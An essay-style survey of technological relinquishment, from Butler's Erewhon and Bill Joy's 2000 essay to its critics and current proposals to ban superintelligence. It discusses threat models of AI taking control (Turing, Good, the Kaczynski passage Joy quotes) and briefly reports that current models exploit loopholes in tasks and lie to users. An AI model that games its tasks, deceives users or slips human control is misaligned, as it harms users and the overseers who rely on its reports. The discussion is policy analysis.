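# Relinquishing dangerous technologies: from Bill Joy's essay to proposals never to build superintelligence

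## What it means to relinquish a technology

Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology that could be built, or not to seek the knowledge it would require. The computer scientist Bill Joy used the word this way in a 2000 essay about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have called for the same restraint with superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance at essentially all cognitive tasks. Their proposals range from a six-month pause to a statutory ban.

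The idea of relinquishing a technology is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller in an unknown country learns from his jailer that only his watch counts against him. About four hundred years earlier, a professor's book had persuaded the country that machines would one day supplant the human race. Its people destroyed all machinery that had come into use within the previous 271 years, a cutoff they reached through a series of compromises, and forbade any further invention. The law treats anyone who breaks the ban as having typhus, which Erewhonians consider one of the worst crimes. The negotiation over the date is realistic, because anyone who wants to give up a technology has to say where it begins.

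### Regulation, delay and non-proliferation

Regulation lets a technology go ahead under rules. A government that licenses AI developers, for example, expects them to keep building. Licensing is one of the options that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider and reject in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and want governments to prevent superintelligence from being built.

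Delaying a technology changes only when it arrives. *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas's essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, distinguishes delay from restraint, which Maas defines as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. Differential development is a third approach, which speeds up protective technologies while slowing hazardous ones. Many long delays in history involved no decision. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which arrived in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. English inventors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

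Non-proliferation limits who may have a technology. States negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it entered into force in 1970. As *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recounts, the treaty's nuclear-weapon states are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Those five kept their bombs, while the other parties agreed not to acquire any. A country that could build a bomb and declines to has relinquished it for itself, but the world as a whole has not relinquished nuclear weapons. Maas reports that governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered.

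The words "that could be developed" matter too, because a state that drops a project its engineers cannot make work has not relinquished a technology. Historians often struggle to tell restraint from failure. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of ten gigatons, 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima weapon, but it was never built. Maas warns that people looking back on such projects tend to assume that they were never viable and that governments would have raced to build them if there had been a chance of success.

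### Four questions to put to any proposal

Proposals to relinquish something differ in what people would give up, for how long, who would give it up, and on what ground.

Relinquishing a technology can mean giving up the knowledge behind it, its development, its deployment or its use. In 2019, a group writing in *Nature* called for a global moratorium on clinical uses of human germline editing, which changes heritable DNA to make genetically modified children. Scher and colleagues would intervene at a much earlier stage with AI. They would leave today's applications in service but prohibit large training runs and restrict research into better algorithms, so researchers would not pursue some knowledge.

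One practical reason to stop AI at the development stage is that a trained model is hard to contain. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), once developers have trained a catastrophically dangerous model, it is prohibitively difficult to verify that they have deleted every copy. Containing the model would then mean controlling all the hardware able to run it, which is much harder than restricting training. The paper also counts weaker systems as dangerous if they could substantially help someone build a harmful one, so on this view a ban on superintelligence would have to cover those systems too.

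The mathematician John von Neumann thought this kind of spread made relinquishment unworkable. In a 1955 article quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he argued that technologies and their underlying sciences are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would hold back one harmful branch. Any separation into useful and harmful subjects "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade." His evidence was the attempt to keep military science apart from open science, which in his view never succeeded for more than about five years. But this is evidence about secrecy, and keeping a discovery from spreading may fail even where persuading people not to make it would work.

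Proposals to relinquish a technology differ in how long the halt would last. A moratorium halts work for a set time or until stated conditions are met. A conditional prohibition has no end date but lapses if stated conditions, such as proof of safety, are met. A permanent prohibition has no condition under which it would lapse; the Erewhonian law is an example. "Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing" (2019) states explicitly that its moratorium is not a permanent ban. It proposes a fixed period with no clinical use at all, after which nations would approve no use unless certain conditions were met. The Los Angeles Times (2019) described the result as a temporary stop with no firm expiry.

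A moratorium and a conditional prohibition can be hard to tell apart. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the same demand as a moratorium. People who declare a moratorium usually expect work to resume. Under a conditional prohibition, work stays stopped unless somebody shows that the conditions hold, and if nobody ever can, the ban is permanent in practice.

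Some thinkers doubt that any ban could last that long. The EA Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture* describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that humanity will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development continues. If Bostrom is right, banning one technology while the rest of science continues only delays it. However, no period of history could refute the conjecture, because a technology that doesn't exist yet could always be developed later.

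Proposals differ on who must give the technology up, from a single laboratory to every government on earth. Under the proposal on germline editing, nations would commit themselves voluntarily and keep the right to make their own decisions. Scher and colleagues think such a loose arrangement would not work for superintelligence. By their rough estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If the two countries paused together without global enforcement, somebody else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Editing embryos in one country does little to endanger people in another, but an uncontrollable AI would threaten people everywhere, including those whose governments had abstained.

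One of the two broad grounds for relinquishment is an ethic of limits, the view that some human limits are worth keeping regardless of the risk of passing them. Suppose doctors could choose an embryo's traits with no medical risk. A parent who still refused, because they thought it was good for a child to have traits nobody picked, would be relying on an ethic of limits. Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health, used similar language when backing the germline moratorium: "Are we going to cross the line toward redesigning ourselves?"

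A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely and how bad an outcome is, weighed against the benefits that would be given up. Scher and colleagues argue this way when they write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and that societies already take stringent precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely, for instance in the nuclear industry.

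Roussel and colleagues put numbers on this weighing. They set the value of winning the race safely at 1, write *C* for the harm of losing control of the system, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their full model has two rival states, but a simplified version with one player, who gets zero by abstaining, shows how the calculation works. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is negative once *C* exceeds about 5.7. If the risk were 1%, *C* would have to exceed 99. The conclusion therefore depends on uncertain inputs. The 15% comes from surveys of researchers' opinions, because there are no past superintelligences from which to estimate a failure rate.

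### Superintelligence and the problem of control

Researchers have no agreed definition of superintelligence, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper defines it as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all economically relevant domains". The Future of Life Institute's definition is stricter, requiring the system to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Both definitions distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at roughly human level in all areas, which would probably come first.

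The idea that such a system would be hard to control dates from the early years of computing. In 1951 Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", a remark included in a timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided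 it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper).

Good's premises imply that the machine could design a better one, but not that each improvement would come as quickly as the last or be as large. They therefore don't establish the explosion he called unquestionable. His proviso that the machine be docile applies however fast the improvements come, because people would be relying on the machine itself to explain how to control it.

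Good did not conclude that people should leave the machine unbuilt either. Good (1962) thought there should eventually be only one such "oracle", under United Nations control, in case several came into conflict. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, according to the abstract in Virginia Tech's record of the paper. Good later reversed this claim, but still did not call for relinquishment. In a biographical note of 1998, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat found the note among papers kept by Good's assistant and reproduces it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

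Modern methods of building AI have made the worry about control more concrete. An automated training process shapes a model's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or adjust the weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers have not solved even easier problems. Users can still coax models into producing outputs that their makers tried to rule out, and models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users. The harder problems, on this account, would appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Scher and colleagues present these points as intuitions, not a full defence. Today's failures show that current training is unreliable, but concluding that a more capable system would seize control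 requires further argument.

As of December 2026, superintelligence remains a stated goal of leading AI companies. AI agents already carry out long software-engineering tasks and write a large share of those companies' code, so they are helping to build their successors, though people still direct the work. *The Closing Window*, from August 2026, describes a rapid rise in capabilities in recent years, with no clear sign of slowing.

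### Which cases, and what they leave out

The main calls to leave superhuman machines unbuilt are Joy's essay, Bill McKibben's book *Enough*, the open letters of 2023 and 2025, a draft treaty, and the bills of 2026 in the US Congress and the UK Parliament. Biology offers three cases for comparison in which work did stop, at least for a time or in some places: biological weapons, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), and mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules). These cases were chosen because work stopped, so they can show how restraint came about but not how often it succeeds.

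A proper count would need many more cases. The research group AI Impacts collects "resisted technological temptations", which its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines as situations in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. The group's wider list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also has a longer set of plausible cases not yet investigated, from airships to the genetic engineering of humans. Some entries don't fit the definition of relinquishment above, since countries that turned against nuclear power were giving up the use of something that already existed.

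Maas adds radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and suspects that even a long list would miss cases. Abandoned projects leave few records, and unbuilt weapons attract less attention than those that were built. Fear explains some decisions to abandon a technology, while cost or bureaucratic infighting explains others.

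## Bill Joy's essay of 2000

The modern argument for relinquishment begins with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, the cover story of Wired magazine in April 2000. Its author, Bill Joy, was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had co-founded, and had been the main designer of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that became a standard in universities. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay for the New York Times, pointed out that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

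Joy had already made the case briefly in an October 1999 talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, later published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). He told Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, that he meant the Wired article to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. The comparison only partly fits, because Einstein wanted the government to take up atomic research, while Joy wanted researchers to hold back.

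### From a hotel bar to the Unabomber

Joy traces his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he was sitting in a hotel bar after a technology conference with John Searle, a philosopher of mind at Berkeley. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, joined them and resumed an argument with Searle from their panel. Kurzweil expected technical progress to accelerate until people became robots or merged with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had regarded sentient robots as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear someone he respected call them a near-term possibility. He never settles Searle's objection, but his warning does not depend on it, since a machine could displace people or wreck an ecosystem without being conscious.

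Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. If people then let the machines make decisions unsupervised, power can pass to the machines without people surrendering it or the machines seizing it. *Man and Machine* (2013) quotes the central step, in which people hand over decisions "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones". Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, and switching off the machines would amount to suicide. If people keep control instead, a small elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anybody else's labour. The elite might exterminate the masses if it is ruthless, or, if it is kind, look after them and engineer away their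 discontent, leaving them with the status of domestic animals.

Kurzweil does not reveal until the next page that Theodore Kaczynski wrote this passage. Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs in a campaign that lasted 17 years. Joy also prints the passage at length before naming its author, and he describes handing the book to friends to watch their reaction. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", but adds, in lines that Markoff quotes, that saying so "does not dismiss his argument" and that he "saw some merit in the reasoning".

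Joy credits the reasoning of only one passage by Kaczynski and does not take up his wider case for bringing down industrial society. He reads the passage as a warning about unintended consequences, such as the resistance that mosquitoes developed to the insecticide DDT. This use of the passage is fair, because an argument can be sound even if its author is a murderer, but it brought Joy some unhelpful publicity. According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, sensationalists seized on the Kaczynski extract, although Joy's thesis was about the risks of future technology.

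Joy found support for Kaczynski's reasoning in *Robot*, a book by Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec wrote that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. When the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected robots to do the same to people through the market. Robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people could not afford to live. Governments could delay this with taxes and laws, but Moravec thought machines would eventually succeed humanity.

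Humans, unlike the marsupials, would be designing their own competitors and writing the rules of the contest. Joy gave a similar answer in an interview for Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), after Moravec had told an audience at Stanford University that people should be proud to usher in a higher form of evolution. Joy said that human evolution had long been cultural rather than genetic. Western societies pay for a social safety net even though business would be more efficient without one, so people can refuse an outcome that competition favours. Joy's proposal depends on people being able to do the same with technology.

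### Self-replication and knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Kaczynski and Moravec were writing about intelligent machines. Joy saw danger more broadly, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). He linked the three because engineered organisms, robots and nanoscale machines could all self-replicate, or copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single replicator can become many. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he compared the process to flu when speaking to Walker. A sneeze passes the virus to one person, and the virus then copies itself. A robot that could do the same would be almost like a wild species such as the rabbit. Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where runaway copying can bring down a service. He thought that in the newer technologies it could do substantial physical damage.

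In nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of atoms, the feared accident is "gray goo", in which tiny replicating machines spread uncontrollably and destroy life. In genetics it is a "white plague", a name Joy takes from a novel by Frank Herbert for an engineered disease that kills widely but selectively. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, quotes Joy's evidence that genetic engineering was already far along: the US Department of Agriculture had approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release, and more than half of the world's soybeans carried genes from other forms of life. The use of these techniques on farms doesn't show that anyone could build a plague.

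Joy also thought that far more people would be able to cause such a disaster. In the twentieth century, a state that wanted nuclear weapons needed rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large-scale work. Of the GNR technologies, he wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", so individuals or small groups could carry out what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He told Walker that biologists hoped to move their laboratory work onto computers, and that the barrier to entry would fall as they succeeded. He told Salon that "crazy people" would be able to make new diseases once everybody owned a computer a million times as powerful and could manufacture whatever they designed on it. But that scenario requires equipment for making the disease as well as software for designing it, so knowledge alone would not be enough.

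Joy forecast that computers would be about a million times as powerful in 2030 as in 2000. He based this on Moore's law, the observation that the performance of computer chips doubles at regular intervals. Doubling every 18 months for 30 years gives 20 doublings, or a factor of just over a million. Joy had until recently expected physical limits to end this growth around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which replaces transistors etched on silicon with individual atoms and molecules, persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years. He thought machines of that power would be enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind, so somebody might build an intelligent robot by 2030, and a robot species would be only a small step further. However, his forecast covers hardware and doesn't explain how anyone would program an intelligent machine. Joy admits that he had never felt he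 was designing one.

### The atomic bomb as a precedent

Joy uses the atomic bomb as evidence of how scientists behave when a dangerous technology is within reach. Fear of Nazi Germany had driven the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the bomb. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists felt that perhaps the work should stop. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led them, argued for continuing because the soon-to-be-founded United Nations should know about atomic weapons in advance. Joy finds this reason a bit strange and thinks momentum is a more likely explanation, since the first test was close. According to Joy, the physicists had earlier worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million.

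After the war, Oppenheimer helped write a report proposing that nations relinquish nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The report led to the Baruch Plan, which the United States submitted to the United Nations in June 1946 and which the UN never adopted. Joy, following the historian Richard Rhodes, explained that Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, had burdened it with sanctions, but that Stalin's government would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. Scientists began to discuss arms control at the Pugwash Conferences only in 1957, which Joy considered "roughly 15 years too late".

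Joy concludes that people have to act before an arms race over GNR starts, because "once such a race begins, it's very hard to end it". The same history also weakens his argument. The plan failed even though only one country had the bomb in 1946 and anyone else who wanted one needed scarce materials and a large industrial effort. Joy concedes that the situation in 1945 was simpler than the one he described.

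### Why Joy thinks only relinquishment is left

Joy reaches relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Some people had suggested leaving Earth as quickly as possible and colonising the galaxy with self-replicating probes. Joy asks who would accept responsibility for the majority of humanity left behind, and suspects that the settlers would take their problems with them. Self-replicating machines are one of those problems, and the settlers would certainly take them because the probes are such machines.

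Joy then considers defences. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had said of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed shield against Soviet missiles, that a local system might let through only a few percent of them but that a national umbrella was nonsense. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* popularised nanotechnology, wanted to build a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy replies that it could develop autoimmune problems and attack the biosphere itself. He also doubts that anyone could build such shields in time. Speaking to Walker, he described the general difficulty in biological terms, saying that a defender has to stop every virus, including ones nobody has seen before.

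Joy calls relinquishment "the only realistic alternative I see". He wants people to hold back the most hazardous technologies, which would mean "limiting our pursuit" of some of the knowledge behind them. He quotes Aristotle on the natural human desire to know, and calls open access to information a bedrock value of his society. But if unlimited research puts everyone in danger of extinction, he writes, common sense demands that people re-examine even these beliefs.

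Joy argues for relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives, but he doesn't consider strict licensing of GNR research, or partial defences that would save many lives but not all. He also holds shields to a harsher standard than relinquishment. When a single release could be fatal, a ban fails if one laboratory evades it, just as a shield fails if one virus gets through. His emphasis on knowledge does suggest a reply. A ban on research could leave a rogue laboratory with much more to work out for itself, because it couldn't copy discoveries that nobody had made.

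### Inspection, an oath and their costs

Joy takes hope from the US decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. To enforce relinquishment, he proposes a verification regime similar to the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", although the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. Inspectors would check activity in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Joy expects verification to be more difficult the harder it is to distinguish forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear inspectors could measure radioactivity and separate military from commercial uses reasonably well. These uses are harder to separate for GNR technologies, which companies were developing for the market.

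Joy acknowledges that inspection would reduce individual privacy and companies' control of their trade secrets, and he expects strong resistance to the loss of freedom. To make inspection tolerable, he suggests new forms of protection for intellectual property. The Register called this idea interesting but judged the verification regime impractical. Joy told Salon that, for example, a company studying a dangerous virus to find a cure might receive an unpublished patent. He immediately doubted his own suggestion because he couldn't see how anyone would enforce a largely secret patent, and said that it sounded like Kafka.

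Verification would also depend on people inside the laboratories. Joy wants scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle even at high personal cost. He cites the Manhattan Project veteran Hans Bethe, who 50 years after Hiroshima called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Joy accepts the same duty. He writes that he has always believed more reliable software makes the world safer, but that he would be "morally obligated to stop this work" if he came to believe the opposite.

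Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, thought individual refusals of this kind seemed weak compared with the threat. Whistleblowing is more likely to work in a company, where colleagues can see what a person is doing. It offers little protection against someone working alone on a powerful computer, and Joy's argument about knowledge-enabled mass destruction is largely about such people.

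### Risk and limits in the same essay

Some of Joy's reasons for relinquishing technologies rest on an estimate of risk and others on an ethic of limits, and he moves between them without saying so. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a reason would still count if somebody proved the technology safe.

The estimates of extinction risk that Joy cites give weak support to his proposal for relinquishment. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy observes that these estimates leave out many horrid outcomes short of extinction. But Leslie's figure covered the next five centuries and dangers of every kind, so it does not show how much of the risk comes from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) or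 how far relinquishment would reduce it. Kurzweil offered a general impression with no calculation behind it.

In his talk to the Academy, Joy also mentions the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated and Leslie studied at length. Its premise is that a person's place in the order of all human births can be treated as a random draw. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. A randomly chosen person is a thousand times more likely to be among the first 100 billion if the total is 200 billion. Someone in that group who had given the smaller total a 1% chance should therefore raise it to about 91%. Joy calls the argument controversial, and Leslie himself treated it as a reason to revise estimates of particular dangers, not as a way to make those estimates.

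A full risk estimate would also require weighing the danger against the benefits given up, which Joy never does. He describes the benefits generously, from cures for disease to very cheap solar power, but doesn't ask how many people would suffer without them. The Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply from a group that favours human enhancement, likens his reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the size of the stakes determines the choice.

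Other passages would keep at least some of their force if the technology were safe. Joy remembers his grandmother, a nurse for almost 70 years, who disapproved of taking antibiotics without real need. He credits her with an awareness of the order of life and the need to respect it, and thinks she would have found it arrogant to design a robotic replacement for humanity. The charge of arrogance doesn't depend on how likely the technology is to cause harm. Yet Joy also writes that such common sense is often right before the scientific evidence arrives, and bacteria did become resistant to antibiotics that doctors overused. On that reading, her respect for the order of life was a way of noticing risks early.

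Joy quotes Henry David Thoreau twice. Thoreau's line about the railroad, "it rides upon us", is a complaint that people have lost mastery of their inventions. His claim that people are rich in proportion to what they can afford to let alone would apply even if technology were perfectly safe. Joy also takes from the Dalai Lama's *Ethics for the New Millennium* the view that neither material progress nor the pursuit of knowledge is the key to happiness. Even a reader who rejects an ethic of limits can use this idea, because if more goods and knowledge add little to happiness, a fairly small chance of disaster is enough to justify forgoing them.

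The two grounds are hardest to distinguish when Joy discusses immortality. Kurzweil hoped that people would live almost for ever by merging with machines. Joy objects that the attempt would raise the risk of extinction. He also questions whether near-immortality is the best utopia, and prefers one based on fraternity, an idea he found in the French writer Jacques Attali. And he doubts that somebody downloaded into a machine would still be themselves, or even human. He is warning about harm if he means that the procedure destroys the person, but relying on an ethic of limits if he would still object when the person survives in a form that is no longer human. He doesn't choose between these readings. He told Walker that people might substantially extend their lives in the bodies they have now, so he was not against long life in itself.

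In the Academy talk, Joy said more directly that science provides "possibilities but no useful limits", and that choices about what people should become have to rest on spiritual, artistic and ethical values. His argument by elimination depends little on such values. Someone who cared nothing for the order of life could accept it, provided they wanted humanity to survive and believed Joy about the danger and the alternatives.

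### Which research, who decides and for how long

Joy writes of technologies that are "too dangerous" but neither lists them nor gives a test for identifying them. Khushf (2004), in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, takes him to mean that people must refrain from developing all such technology. Joy's own wording is narrower, and he told Salon that genetic engineers were "doing really good stuff". Self-replication, the danger he stresses most, might have served as a test for robots and nanoscale machines, but not for genetics, because the organisms that engineers alter already replicate. Joy told Salon that society would have to restrict people's actions, the information or the tools, but did not say which.

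Joy is also inconsistent about whom to restrain. In the Salon interview he was worried only about dangerous individuals, not commercial companies. But he told Walker that he was less concerned about a James Bond megalomaniac than about a normal business venture causing a disaster nobody foresaw. A government could keep dangerous methods from individuals by letting only responsible firms use them, but to prevent an industrial accident it would have to restrict those firms too.

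Joy's essay doesn't say who would decide, only what would follow "if we could agree, as a species". When Salon asked whether an international body or scientists should control the technology, he replied with seven reasons why regulating it would be harder than regulating nuclear technology. One was speed, and another was that nobody could call back something deadly once it was loose in the environment. He told Walker that society lacked the institutions for such decisions and would have to develop them. The Pugwash Conferences, his model for addressing the problem, are a forum for discussion and can't forbid anything. Dixon found few practical measures in the essay beyond relinquishment itself. Joy told Markoff that he was not sure anyone could rein in development in the commercial world.

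Joy does not say how long relinquishment should last. Giving up a technology because it is too dangerous suggests a ban that would end if somebody made the technology safe. But Joy also writes that certain knowledge is best forgone, and he gives no date or condition, which sounds permanent. In the interview with Walker he seems to want only delay, since he imagines people agreeing that they can get "wherever we want to go" without rushing. He did not expect any of these soon. In April 2000 he told Salon that the world was a very long way from any prospect of action, and that people would have to hope nobody made the breakthrough to "wild self-replication" in the meantime.

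## The replies to Joy and the fate of his three technologies

Joy wrote that his immediate hope was for a much larger discussion, and the first replies appeared within weeks. His main critics granted that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could be dangerous, but they doubted that anyone could give up whole fields of technology, or thought that trying would cause too many deaths, or that Joy had underestimated society's ability to respond.

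### Kurzweil and fine-grained relinquishment

Ray Kurzweil, whose book had first alarmed Joy, shared many of his fears. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He often defended Joy against people who thought such scenarios infeasible.

Kurzweil thought these sceptics wrongly assumed that progress would continue at its present pace. His example, printed in Partisan Review (2002), was a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who had said that runaway nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil considered this a good estimate at the current rate of progress, but believed that the rate was doubling every ten years. If so, the first decade brings about 14 years' worth of progress at the old rate, the second 29 and the third 58, so a hundred years' worth takes only thirty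 years. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on measuring the rate of "paradigm shifts", and there is no agreed unit for that.

Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. He thought Joy wanted to abandon whole fields, such as nanotechnology, and considered this untenable because many separate projects with different goals were all making components smaller. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would give up only narrow, dangerous applications within a field. His main example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Under the guideline, nanotechnologists would not develop physical entities that can replicate in a natural environment. Another example was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. In nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture",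 a replicator would have to get its code from a secure central server, so the operators could stop it from copying itself.

Kurzweil admits that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, because organisms carry their own code. Fine-grained relinquishment therefore offered the least protection in genetics, the field that both men expected to become dangerous first. Kurzweil also quotes with approval Kaczynski's argument that medicine depends on chemistry, physics and computing, so nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep only the good. This undermines Kurzweil's own proposal, because if benefits and dangers are so entangled, a narrow ban will be hard to draw too. The guideline on replicators avoids this difficulty only if industry does not need machines that replicate in the wild.

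His main practical argument was that a broad ban would push research underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation and give terrorists a monopoly on deadly expertise. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt the advance of GNR.

Joy had conceded that inspection would reduce privacy. He could also have replied that research would slow if it went underground. Kurzweil attributes progress to competition among many projects and the prospect of profit, and a hidden laboratory could neither sell its products nor recruit openly. A government can overcome these handicaps, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention. But a government could also evade a fine-grained ban, and Kurzweil's own plan includes regulators and computer-assisted police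 surveillance.

Kurzweil used computer viruses to show that defence can work. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but an "immune system" of protective software developed. He put the damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and communication links. Joy had already partly answered this in his essay by noting that runaway copying on a network can at worst take the network down. Kurzweil thought this difference in danger helped his case, because people release computer viruses more freely and defenders stay fairly relaxed when the viruses rarely kill, whereas a lethal replicator would meet a much more intense response.

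However, Kurzweil was measuring average damage, while Joy was worried about the worst case. Engineers can improve antivirus software after an attack because they survive to study the attack. Suppose a biological defence stops 99.9% of releases. Over a thousand releases, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. That is too high if a single release can kill most of humanity. Computer viruses may also have done relatively little damage partly because their makers held back. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview with Wired (Reiss, 2003), Joy said people were just lucky that nobody had sent round a virus that erased their disk drives.

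### Forgone cures and people who refuse

In the Extropy Institute's reply of May 2000, the philosopher Max More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He thought six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies with such large medical and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. He argued that if only responsible people held back, they would disarm themselves and leave the technology to people full of hatred and ambition. More conceded that less cautious developers would ignore fine-grained relinquishment too. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and work on defences.

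Restraint amounts to disarmament only if possessing a technology protects people. A stock of engineered plague does not protect anyone from somebody else's plague, although research on plagues may help produce a vaccine. If Joy is right about accidents, faster development also adds risk, because each additional laboratory is another place where an accident could start.

More's ethical objection was that billions of people suffer from illnesses that GNR might cure. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people have learned to rationalise. About six billion people were alive in 2000, and somewhat more than 50 million died each year. On a rough calculation, relinquishment that reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million of them in expectation, but it would lose as many lives as it saved if it delayed a cure for every cause of death by little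 more than a year. More's objection is therefore serious if only people already alive count, but someone who also gives weight to future generations could accept a much longer delay.

Joy told Reiss that clean water would do more against disease than high-tech medicine, and that helping the world's poor did not require much economic growth. His answer is reasonable about poverty, but not about ageing.

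Even if relinquishment did improve humanity's chances of survival, More would not necessarily choose it. He finds "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate" and values the drive to overcome human limits, which he thinks is worth some danger. This view reverses the ethic of limits. It also means that he and Joy could disagree about relinquishment even if they agreed on the probability of every outcome.

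### Brown and Duguid on how society responds

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy had left people out of his forecasts. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they compared him with the futurists of the 1950s who expected a nuclear power plant in every home. In a longer reply in 2001, they added that, as late as 1974, experts predicted the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century. It had about 100, after protest, regulation and technical problems slowed construction. They accused Joy of "tunnel vision", in which a forecaster treats every step after the first as trivial.

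Their best current example was genetically modified food. The industry had seemed unstoppable, but within about a year companies were facing boycotts and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. This resistance was weaker than it looked. By 2019, farmers in 29 countries were growing modified crops on about 190 million hectares, according to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology.

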